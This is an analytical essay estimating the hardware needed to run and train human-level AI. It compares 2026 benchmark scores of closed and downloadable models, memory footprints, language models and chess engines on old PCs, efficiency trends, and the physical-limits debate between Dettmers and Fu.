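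Some critics reply that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two black boxes and compare their outputs. They argue that the concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands, while engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. This may be a good reason not to call the models intelligent, but it makes little difference to the hardware question, because whether a computer can do an adult's intellectual work depends on the work it produces.

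The weaker step in the argument is inferring that a model in the expert tier can also do an adult's ordinary work. A person who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember last week's meeting and learn a new colleague's preferences, so a hard exam is good evidence of these abilities in people. But an AI can do well on hard exams without them. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories.

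### What the best models could do in late 2026

Chen and colleagues' expert tier requires olympiad gold medals. AI had reached that standard in mathematics by July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. In software, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

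Hardly anyone could do either, but both involve solving problems that other people have set. Von Neumann also founded new fields, such as game theory. Byrnes's bar includes that talent for finding new questions, and these results are no evidence that the models have it.

Tests on many smaller tasks give a broader picture. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, introduced a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train for, make up 60 per cent of the score. The table compares the best closed models, available only through the developer's service, with the best downloadable ones, whose parameters anyone can copy.

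| Test | Task | Best closed model | Best downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 46% | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research done on a computer | 63% | 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 72% | 45% |
| HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 68% | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and operating a computer by text commands | No higher than 67% | 67% |
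| Whole index | All nine tests, weighted | 58 | 46 |

The downloadable model is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in the first row and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in all the others. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's parameters about a week after Artificial Analysis published these results. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score on the index to 65, according to PYMNTS.

These percentages rank the models against each other. Without results for people on the same tasks, they don't show whether a model is above or below human level. A score of 46 per cent could be better or worse than a good programmer's. Some questions are deliberately very difficult. The physics test, for example, leaves out 30 of its original 70 questions because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts.

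The scores show that the models are unreliable. On FrontierCode, where an attempt scores zero if it fails any essential check, even the best model produces unacceptable work more than half the time. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, the best model passed every check on only 33 per cent of tasks.

Unreliability matters more on long tasks. The research organisation METR measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used METR's data to estimate that closed models can handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours at that 50 per cent success rate, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports. A project of five such tasks, each depending on the last, would succeed about 3 per cent of the time if nobody corrected any mistakes. A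 working year contains 170 to 250 tasks of that length. People make mistakes too, but a good employee notices many of them and asks for help.

Employees also learn on the job. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories means it could not do this in any lasting way. Reynolds says many models imitate memory by rereading very long records or searching outside files. The score dates from 2025, so newer models may do better. It also doesn't measure how much hardware continual learning would need.

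A high test score is poor evidence that a model can do a whole job. Hendrycks and colleagues leave specialised professional skills out of their score and say that it doesn't directly predict automation.

### The hardware one copy occupies

If the best closed models meet a standard, existing data centres are powerful enough to meet it, because they already run those models. This can be shown without an estimate based on the brain. It answers the question for conversation, and for anyone who accepts Chen and colleagues' expert tier, leaving open only whether smaller machines are powerful enough. Existing data centres might also be powerful enough for the harder standards, but no existing system demonstrates that they are.

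Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so outsiders can't say exactly how much hardware a copy needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4, an older model from 2023, has 1.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, storing them would take 23 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each.

The sizes of the large downloadable models are known. Tom's Hardware puts the files of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 TB. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for it, and several machines for heavy traffic, for which Mozilla's figure is 64 chips or more. The parameters alone would need 20 H100s, slightly more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep undeclared. At the small end, a compressed version of Thinking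 Machines' Inkling-Small needs at least 180 GB and fits on a single B300 data-centre chip.

These requirements are for one set of parameters, which can serve many conversations at once. Running even one artificial worker at a normal speed would take at least eight fast chips, but multiple workers could share them.

Running a model slowly takes far less hardware. At four bits per parameter, one 8 TB solid-state drive could hold a model of 16 trillion parameters, nearly six times the size of Kimi K3. If a closed model meets some standard of human-level AI and is no larger than that, a PC could store it, and could probably run it very slowly if the model leaves most of its parameters unused for each token. The obstacle would be getting the parameters, which the developer keeps secret.

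### How far the models on smaller machines trail

Downloadable models trail closed ones by a few months, and several groups have measured the delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The downloadable Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

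Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models were an average of four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. That gap was eight points on Epoch's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated the delay at 4.4 months using METR's task lengths. The delay is longer for some skills, such as computer security. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model at computer security tasks, performs as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

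All of these figures could be too low because, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release anything.

Models that fit on one consumer graphics card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best model for a single RTX 5090 matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for instance, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch AI warned that the true lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests.

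An April comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026) implies a similar delay. Two models with about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, matched the overall scores of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On tasks that involve acting through software, Qwen scored 55 and GPT-5 at its medium setting scored 46. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises invented answers, the small models scored −42 and −45, while GPT-5 scored −10.

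Small models can store fewer facts than large ones. A model with 27 billion parameters can hold at most about 12 GB, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. But that is roughly Byrnes's first estimate of how much a person knows, and most adults would also do badly on a test of obscure facts. The small models' tendency to make up answers is a more serious failing, because a capable adult usually knows when to say "I don't know".

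The best model that fit on a single card by late 2026 was probably Qwen3.8 27B, which Alibaba released in August. It scored 52 on an older version of the Intelligence Index, up from 38 for its predecessor, according to Qubrid, which sells access to such models. That was about 11 points below the leading closed model, judging by Mozilla's figures for the same version. But it scores only 20 on the new version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*.

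| Model | Smallest hardware | Score on the new index | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not published | 65 | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Probably like Kimi K3: eight data-centre chips, or a PC with a large drive | 46 | 3 months |
| GLM-5.3 | A PC with a large drive | 32 | 6 to 7 months, on security tasks |
| Qwen3.8 27B | One 24 GB graphics card, at four bits | 20 | 6 to 12 months for earlier models of this size |

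The change of index had the same effect on larger models. The best downloadable model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Developers may have tuned these models for the public tests, which would explain why they did worse on private ones. If so, the estimated delays in months understate how far the models lag in practical work. Another possibility is that the new tests are harder, which leaves more room for the leaders to pull ahead. In that case, small models may still be nearly as good as the leaders at everyday tasks.

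The Kimi K3.1 Pro row is the relevant one for the claim that a slow machine would be enough. An owner who accepts less than one token per second can run a model that fits on a drive but not on the card, and the best such model is only about three months behind the best in the world. Mozilla's report calls Kimi K3 open but says most people who have it can't run it, which is true only of running it at a useful speed.

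More time to think raises a small model's score, but not to the level of a stronger model at its lowest setting. Qwen3.8 27B scores 10 with no reasoning before it answers and 20 at its longest setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost. Weak hardware can still run a model if slow answers are acceptable, but these results give no sign that extra thinking time can make up for using a weaker model.

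More thinking also makes each task take longer. At its longest thinking setting, Qwen takes 28.8 minutes per task at 64 tokens per second, or about 110,000 tokens. If Kimi K3 needed as many tokens, the laptop in the *WARP* test would take two to three days per task.

The scores in the table are for the versions testers ran, usually on a company's servers. A compressed copy on a PC may perform worse. Hackaday's *LLM Moats Quickly Evaporating* (2026) describes one user's comparison of compressed copies of Qwen3.8 27B, in which the one-bit copy ran easily in 16 GB of memory but gave mixed results. A reader commented that the four-bit copy, which fits on a 24 GB graphics card, performs remarkably close to the original. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that the software may not run the model well even on a card that can hold it.

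Moonshot published Kimi K3 in a four-bit format, so a four-bit copy loses nothing. But the laptop ran a three-bit copy, which may not match the full model's scores, so it would need direct testing. Running FrontierCode's 132 tasks three times each, as Artificial Analysis does, would take between two and three years at two to three days per attempt.

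## Allowing for better software

Language models show what existing hardware can do with today's programs, but the claim that existing hardware is enough also covers programs nobody has written. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the boldest guess about how little hardware such a program could need. In a written conversation in late 2021, Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance, asked him how much improvement people could get from existing hardware by working only on algorithms. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could "probably do human-equivalent human-speed general intelligence on a 286", perhaps with less fine motor control. When Ngo explained that he meant human researchers with about a decade, Yudkowsky replied that it would not surprise him if human efforts eventually "asymptoted out at AGI on a home computer from 1995", meaning that progress would level off there. He didn't know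 whether getting close would take a hundred years or a thousand.

The 286 claim is about the best program that could exist, and the 1995 claim is about the best one people would ever find. Neither is a forecast for this century. The 286 claim is also stricter than the claim that existing hardware could run human-level AI slowly, because it requires human speed.

Byrnes knew of no written justification for either claim when he wrote *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. Yudkowsky does give a general reason to distrust estimates based on the brain. Brains and chips use energy so differently that nobody could work out a chip's power consumption from a brain's, and he expects the same of computation. He thinks anyone who learned how the first AGI works would stop believing in the comparison. Ngo answered that learning more about how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees had moved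 him away from Yudkowsky's position. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument shows only that the minimum hardware is unknown, and gives no reason to put it as low as a 286.

### Looking for a lower limit

One way to test such claims is to find something a human-level AI must do that the machine can't. Cogliati tried this for the Commodore 64's 64 KiB in *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, using language and simulation. His list of 10,000 words is too big for the memory, but only just. Compressing it by 14 per cent would make it fit, with no room left for what the words mean. His simulation is a cube of particles, ten on each side. Storing nine four-byte numbers for each particle, at the start and at the end, takes

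1,000 × 9 × 4 × 2 = 72,000 bytes,

which is also slightly more than 64 KiB.

He thinks someone could prove that 512 KiB is also too little for fluent language. Language programs commonly represent each word as a list of at least 100 numbers that capture how people use it. At one byte per number, 512 KiB holds about 5,000 words and nothing else. SHRDLU, an early program that discussed a world of toy blocks, would fit, but its vocabulary was under 500 words. This suggests that 512 KiB is too little but doesn't prove it, because the calculation assumes that a program must store words this way.

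An AI's instructions take up little space. Cogliati guesses that 64 KiB could hold the code to train and run a language model, plus a simple physics simulation. Knowledge needs far more. A 286's 16 MB of RAM could hold only about an eighth of what Landauer estimated a person remembers, but a disk can hold the rest.

A drive does not make the processor faster, though. A 12-megahertz 286 carries out roughly two million instructions per second. A person speaks about three words per second, so a program that talked at that rate would have about 700,000 instructions for each word, including all the thinking behind it. The smallest language model that hobbyists run on old PCs has 260,000 parameters and needs about 520,000 operations per token, and it can only write very simple stories. A superintelligence on a 286 would have to fit an adult's thinking into about the same amount of arithmetic. Nobody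 has proved that impossible, but the 286's speed is five million times lower than the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

The objection about video rules out sharp vision at human speed on a 286, but not human-level AI, since blind people do every kind of intellectual work. Video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames per second contains 9.2 million pixels per second. That leaves the 286 about 1.3 clock cycles per pixel, fewer than the two its fastest instructions take. At 160 by 120 pixels and ten frames per second, it would have about 60 cycles per pixel, enough for some simple processing.

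Neither speed limit rules out a slow AI, but on a 286 it would have to be very slow. Byrnes's lowest figure, after his hundredfold reduction for not simulating cells, is 10¹¹ operations per second. At that figure, a 286 would take 14 hours to do one second of thinking, even if its drive delivered the data instantly.

### Chess programs on old computers

Cogliati suggested learning about these limits by testing how little hardware a program needs to play chess or Go at an expert level. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a user of the forum LessWrong, had already done much of this for chess. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using 30 processors and 480 special chess chips. Hippke wanted to know what a computer of that time could have done with modern software.

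Hippke ran about 10,000 games between Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, and slowed-down versions of itself, along with some older programs for calibration. He imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine, and used old benchmarks to match each limit to a real processor. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about 91 per cent.

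| Program | Machine | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6, a 1990s program | 90 MHz Pentium | 2,415 |
| Stockfish 8 | 100 MHz 486 of 1994 | 2,850, Kasparov's level |
| Stockfish 8 | 300 MHz Pentium II, a desktop chip of 1997 | About 3,000 |
| Stockfish 8 | PC of about 2020 | About 3,400 |

The Pentium II figure comes from a follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), and Rebel's rating from *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). The ratings come from different sources, so small differences mean little. But with modern software, an ordinary desktop could have beaten the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that better software helped as much as a little over ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

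In the reverse experiment, Rebel 6 played 1,000 games against Stockfish on modern hardware and lost every one, so the fast machine did not make up for the old program's weaknesses.

Hippke never ran Stockfish on an actual 486, and his tests gave it the same amount of RAM at every speed, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. His results also suggest that the gains from better software are limited. On the even slower PCs of the 386 era, modern software has less of an advantage because no program can do much with so few instructions. He expects future chess software will never extend the gain beyond a factor of 1,000. Programs based on neural networks do worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach 3,000 points, and an old machine may not be able to load a large network.

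Even if better software cut the computation needed by the full factor of 1,000, a 1995 home computer could not run human-level AI at human speed. Cogliati takes Yudkowsky's machine to be something like a 90 MHz Pentium, which can do at most about 90 million operations per second. Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ per second is about 11 million times as many. With the thousandfold saving, the AI would still think about 11,000 times slower than a person, so an hour's thinking would take about 15 months.

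Chess may be a poor guide to other kinds of thinking. Christiano uses it to argue that how hard a task feels is weak evidence of how much computation it needs, since chess seemed to demand a whole human mind and turned out to need less than an insect's brain. He thinks AIs no more sophisticated than crows could do a significant part of people's intellectual work. He also finds it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people in those fields.

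But the same uncertainty means that some tasks could need more than people expect. Yudkowsky pointed out to Ngo that the methods that won at chess had failed at Go, which needed new ones, and that driving had looked well suited to machine learning until the rarest situations on the road proved difficult. Scientists and managers lack the advantages of a chess program, which has all the rules, can describe the whole board in a few dozen bytes and can determine with certainty when it has won. Hippke expects limits on memory and waiting time to cap the gains in many fields, and remarks that no algorithm will make an Atari drive a car. He would like to see similar measurements for speech and image recognition.

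Byrnes doubts that a better design than the brain's would save very much. He thinks leaving out things an AI doesn't need, such as the sense of smell, would save perhaps a factor of two. He expects larger savings from the difference between nerve cells and chips. He thinks the cerebellum exists largely to compensate for how slowly nerves carry signals, so a computer, whose signals are fast, may not need an equivalent.

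### Language models on old computers

Language models are closer than chess programs to what people mean by human-level AI, and hobbyists have run some very small ones on old PCs. They used a 700-line program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, adapted for old software. Yeo (2025) ran it under the operating system MS-DOS on computers from the early 1990s to 2024. EXO Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98* describes a similar test on a Pentium II. The table gives speeds in tokens per second.

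| Machine | 260,000 parameters | 15 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 66 MHz 486, early 1990s | 2.08 | Not given |
| 200 MHz Pentium laptop, 1996 | 15.32 | 0.43 |
| Pentium II with Windows 98 (EXO Labs) | 39.31 | 1.03 |
| 667 MHz Pentium III, 2001 | 80.04 | 2.35 |
| Desktop PC, 2024 | 927.27 | 15.95 |

The 486 produced text at close to the speed of speech. *Yeo Kheng Meng Laughs at Energy-Hungry LLMs, Gets Llama 2 Running Locally*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, explains that Karpathy trained these models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, to give weak machines some basic language ability. The models can continue a children's story, but they can't answer questions or do useful work.

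A more capable model takes far longer. EXO Labs give a speed of 0.0093 tokens per second for a model with a billion parameters, based on benchmarks. At nearly two minutes per token, a 50-token reply would take an hour and a half. Even at one byte per parameter, the model would fill a gigabyte, far more RAM than home computers had in 1998, so most of it would have to stay on the drive. Still, a model of this size can hold a simple conversation, which no PC could do in 1998 because nobody had the parameters.

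The 2024 desktop ran the larger model only 37 times as fast as the 1996 laptop. The MS-DOS program presumably used just one of the desktop's processor cores and none of its newer instructions. Software written for the desktop would run the model much faster.

Software can also make better use of a disk. *Disk-Routed Chat 0.5B β v2 (frontier training stack)* describes an experimental model with about 500 million parameters, 422 million of them in a table on a solid-state drive. The model reads only two rows of the table for each token, so a hard drive that can fetch 100 separate pieces of data per second could supply data for 50 tokens per second. This nearly removes the disk delay but leaves the arithmetic, because the other 77 million parameters are still used for every token. At the rate EXO Labs measured for the 15-million-parameter model, a Pentium II would produce only about one token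 every five seconds. The developer presents the model as an efficiency result, not as a useful assistant.

More recent computers have gained much more from new software. point.free's *A 10 year old Xeon is all you need* describes running a Gemma 4 model, released by Google in 2026, on a recycled server with a 2016 processor, 128 GB of slow RAM and no graphics card. When that processor was new, no program existed that could write and reason as well on any computer.

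### How fast the requirements have fallen

When Ngo asked his question, he had in mind OpenAI's finding that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or halved about every 16 months. Scher and colleagues based their draft treaty on a faster trend, a factor of three per year.

The model size needed for a given task has fallen at least as quickly. GPT-4, released in 2023, had an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters. By April 2026, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters matched the overall test scores of GPT-5, which is far more capable than GPT-4. The number of parameters needed to match GPT-4 on such tests therefore fell at least 67-fold in about three years, or by a factor of about four per year. Part of this reduction comes from having the small model write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which makes it slower.

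Better software around a model can improve its results without changing its size. Dettmers (2026), in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, describes work he began in 2024 with a model of eight billion parameters that could fix almost none of the bugs in SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects. He found that it kept getting the names of functions slightly wrong. When he added a search that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, the model solved 7 per cent. Making sure that its commands always ended properly raised this to 14 per cent, and further fixes raised it to 24 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 25 per cent at the time. Dettmers expects that the abilities of the leading coding models could fit into 100 billion parameters, or maybe 32 billion.

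Suppose someone wrote a human-level program that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and its requirements then fell at one of the rates measured for training. The table gives a purely arithmetic projection of how long it would be before each machine could run the program at human speed.

| Machine | Reduction needed | At a factor of 44 every seven years | At a factor of 3 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 12 times | 5 years | 2 years |
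| 90 MHz Pentium | 11 million times | 30 years | 15 years |
| 286 | 500 million times | 37 years | 18 years |

The last two rows are not believable forecasts. They reach the 286 long before Yudkowsky himself would expect human researchers to reach even the Pentium. Extrapolating model size gives an equally odd result. At four bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 GB. If it shrank by a factor of four every year, it would fit into 16 MB in about five years. But 16 MB of parameters can't store more than 16 MB of knowledge, however good the training, so either the model must lose most of its knowledge or the trend must slow down, at a point that can't be read off the trend line.

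Forecasts based on trends can also miss sudden jumps. Yudkowsky told Ngo that making a fixed method more efficient often gains much less than switching to a different one. For years, he said, neural networks with many layers did not work, however large people made them, until a new training method in about 2006 helped start modern deep learning. Ngo wasn't sure that this was a break from the trend, since neural networks seemed to have improved fairly steadily over several decades. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by smooth curves people draw afterwards, unless someone had used the same curve to make correct predictions at the time.

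He doesn't think that training huge networks is the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence, and expects another method to replace it if the world lasts another 10 or 20 years. The blogger lsusr made a similar prediction in *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* (2021). lsusr suspected, admittedly on gut instinct, that a handful of scientific papers could describe how the brain learns. He gave a better than 50 per cent chance that the method would run well enough on ordinary chips for a startup to build a superintelligence. A commenter objected that evolution may have produced a complicated method, although people could then build an intelligence that works differently.

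### The argument from physical limits

A month before his post about coding agents, Dettmers published an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He is a professor and a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, and developed widely used methods of quantisation. He complains that people who predict AGI treat computation as an abstract idea, when every calculation has to happen somewhere and its data has to travel there. His argument has several steps:

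1. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheap, but moving data gets relatively more expensive. A designer could easily put 10¹⁹ FLOP/s on one chip, but no memory could keep it supplied.
2. Graphics chips stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then they have gained from features that manufacturers can add only once, such as faster memory and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements in how companies connect the chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.
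3. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to pay for that growth in AI, and now they can't, so making models bigger has perhaps one or two years left.
4. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, is already close to the physical optimum, so better software won't make up the difference.

His definition of AGI also requires physical work, which he thinks robots will not learn because collecting real-world data costs too much. This argument does not apply to a system that does only intellectual work.

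Dettmers's first step is sound, and it describes the same problem that slows a mind running from a disk. But his second and third steps are about future progress. Even if chips never improved again, the ones people already own might still be powerful enough, and Dettmers doesn't estimate how much computation a human-level AI needs. He argues that human brains have reached the limit of what a mother's body can feed. If so, human-level intelligence runs on the energy in a person's food, which gives little reason to think it is physically out of reach.

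The fourth step matters most here, because it would rule out the large savings that Yudkowsky imagines. Dettmers argues for it on the grounds that a transformer combines the simplest way of processing nearby information with the simplest way of gathering it from further away. That may make the transformer an excellent design for processing text on a graphics chip, but it doesn't show that a human-level AI has to do the same processing, just as an efficient design for Deep Blue's chips wouldn't have shown that chess needed 480 of them. Dettmers himself warns the big AI companies that better software could turn their hardware into a liability.

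Dan Fu replied within days. According to Together AI's summary of his reply, leading training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' rated arithmetic speed, and running a model often uses less than 10 per cent. He adds that the models of 2025 came from older hardware and so did not yet reflect the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Test scores from late 2026 show that progress has continued since then.

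Perfect use of the chips would make training at most five times faster, and running a model perhaps 10 to 50 times faster. These gains are useful but small compared with the factors of millions between a 1995 home computer and most estimates of the computing power needed. Part of the gain also comes from serving many users at once, so a single slow mind couldn't get all of it. Dettmers and Fu later discussed their essays on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where they came closest to agreeing about AI's practical usefulness and how it spreads through the economy.

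*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, puts the limits much further away. It cites an estimate that chips of the current type could still become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and argues that software could improve by a factor of about 10¹². For the software figure, it estimates that a human brain performs 10²⁴ operations while learning over a lifetime, and assumes that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹. If each operation were equally useful in both, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought allows another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ for improving on human learning, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, their lessons could be much better, and evolution searched blindly for the brain's design. Together, these give a possible improvement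 of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵.

Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the larger part of the range rests on guesses about how much better a system could learn than a brain does. The figure also measures how efficiently a system could be trained. More efficient training doesn't necessarily reduce the compute needed to run the system, so estimates of that compute can't simply be divided by this figure. Dividing Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ operations per second by the full 10¹² would imply that a human-level AI needs only 1,000 operations per second, or about 300 for each spoken word.

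## Allowing for learning as well as running

A PC that can run a neural network may be far too weak to train it. Training means running the network again and again on examples and adjusting its parameters slightly each time. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to name the object in one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. At its rated speed, an RTX 4090 could classify a picture in about a tenth of a millisecond but would take 33 hours to train the classifier.

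Training a leading language model on one RTX 4090 would take impractically long. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The card would need 190,000 years to match it. Many good models take less. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That total includes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows training on text, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there noted that the biggest Claude models could still have used more. Even 10²⁶ FLOP would take the card 38,000 years.

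These totals leave out failed attempts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that AI companies also use a great deal of computing power on experiments to find out which training methods work.

Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't have to train it, so the computation needed for training doesn't count against the claim that a PC could run a human-level AI, though it does affect who could make one.

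### Twenty times or several hundred million times

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. By contrast, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

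Suppose a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's cautious figure. Running it for a year takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Training it would take 6 × 10²² operations at a ratio of 20, and about 10³⁰ at a ratio of 300 million. The table compares a gaming card with the largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. It assumes both run at their full rated speed, which real training never reaches.

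| What the training produces | FLOP | One RTX 4090 | Largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10¹⁹ | 33 hours | Under a second |
| Human-level AI, at Byrnes's ratio | 6 × 10²² | 24 years | 90 seconds |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 years | 8 days |
| Human-level AI, at Karnofsky's ratio | 10³⁰ | 380 million years | 46 years |

If Karnofsky's ratio is right, a gaming PC could run a human-level AI that no existing data centre could train in a reasonable time. This might not be true for long. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate training runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP about five years after Grok 4.

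A more recent estimate falls between the two ratios. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a future AI whose training hardware could run millions of copies of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training took three months, a million copies could do 2.5 to 25 million years of human-speed thinking in another three months.

Grok 4 was trained with about 8,000 times as much computation as Byrnes's ratio would allow for a human-level AI. One of the unsolved puzzles of AI that Gwern lists in *LLM Catapult* is why people learn from far less data than neural networks do, and probably with less computation.

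### Why people might be cheaper to train

Byrnes's own answer is that "different algorithms are different". Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting framework Karnofsky used, had considered estimating AI training from the computation in a human lifetime. She centred her estimate on computers being 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person receives. Byrnes replied in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that nobody yet knows how the brain's algorithm works, so the data needs of existing models are weak evidence about it. If he is right, someone could train a human-level AI on a gaming PC in 24 years, or much sooner on a few dozen data-centre chips. With Cotra's factor of 1,000, the PC would take 24,000 years.

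Another explanation is that human brains are very large for the amount of data they receive. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that a network of the brain's size should ideally learn for millions of years, far longer than early humans could live. A rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla model gives a similar result. For a fixed amount of computation, it recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Treating each of 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter gives 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 21 million years of listening to speech nonstop.

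Jacob Cannell makes much the same argument about language. He estimates that the brain's language areas use 10²¹ to 10²² operations while a person grows up, compared with 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3 on nearly a thousand times as much text. He thinks the brain can add synapses easily but has limited time to learn, while AI companies have plenty of text and too little memory.

On this explanation, the human ratio is low largely because a big brain takes a lot of energy to run. AI companies do the opposite, training a smaller model for longer so that it costs less to use. That suits someone who only wants to run the model on a PC. Training with as little data as a person gets would require a much larger network, and so a machine with far more memory.

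Byrnes thinks this is partly right but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He believes the brain's memory is much smaller than the argument requires, and that the Chinchilla rule probably doesn't apply to the cortex. He also points out that people's skills level off, which would be surprising if they had received only a tiny fraction of the training they could use. His point about memory is the weakest, because under the Chinchilla rule even 100 billion parameters would require 21,000 years of speech.

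People also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so counting only words understates how much data they learn from. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objected that a comparison that counts sensory data should also include blind and deafblind people, who receive much less of it, and the images AI models train on.

A third possibility is that evolution did most of the training, so a baby's brain starts with something like a learning method refined over millions of lifetimes. Repeating a million lifetimes at 6 × 10²² operations each would take 6 × 10²⁸ operations, or 24 million years on the gaming card. Cotra used evolution's total computation as an upper limit, but *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* argues that her limit may be far too low.

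Still, someone would have to do that work only once. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so whatever evolution built into the brain would fit on a USB stick. Once a large laboratory had found an equivalent, others could copy it and train from there. Byrnes mostly rejects this explanation and thinks a small team could work out the brain's built-in design with some trial and error.

He also doubts that the ratio matters much for regulation. If it is 20, people could train a human-level AI on hardware that nobody can trace. If it is several hundred million, only a few closely watched companies could train one. But he expects the model's parameters to leak eventually, and adapting a leaked model takes far less computation than training a new one.

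### The memory that training needs

Training takes much more memory than running because the program has to store several numbers for every parameter. One is the gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would affect the model's error. Adam, the most widely used optimiser (the part of the program that turns gradients into adjustments), keeps two running averages per parameter. The program usually also keeps a more precise copy of each parameter, because many adjustments are too small to register in 16 bits. The program must also keep the activations, the intermediate results from each layer, until it has calculated the gradients.

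For a typical language model with 100 billion parameters in 80 layers, the total comes to about 1.7 TB.

| Data | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 16 bits | 2 | 200 GB |
| Gradients | 2 | 200 GB |
| More precise copy of the parameters | 4 | 400 GB |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 | 800 GB |
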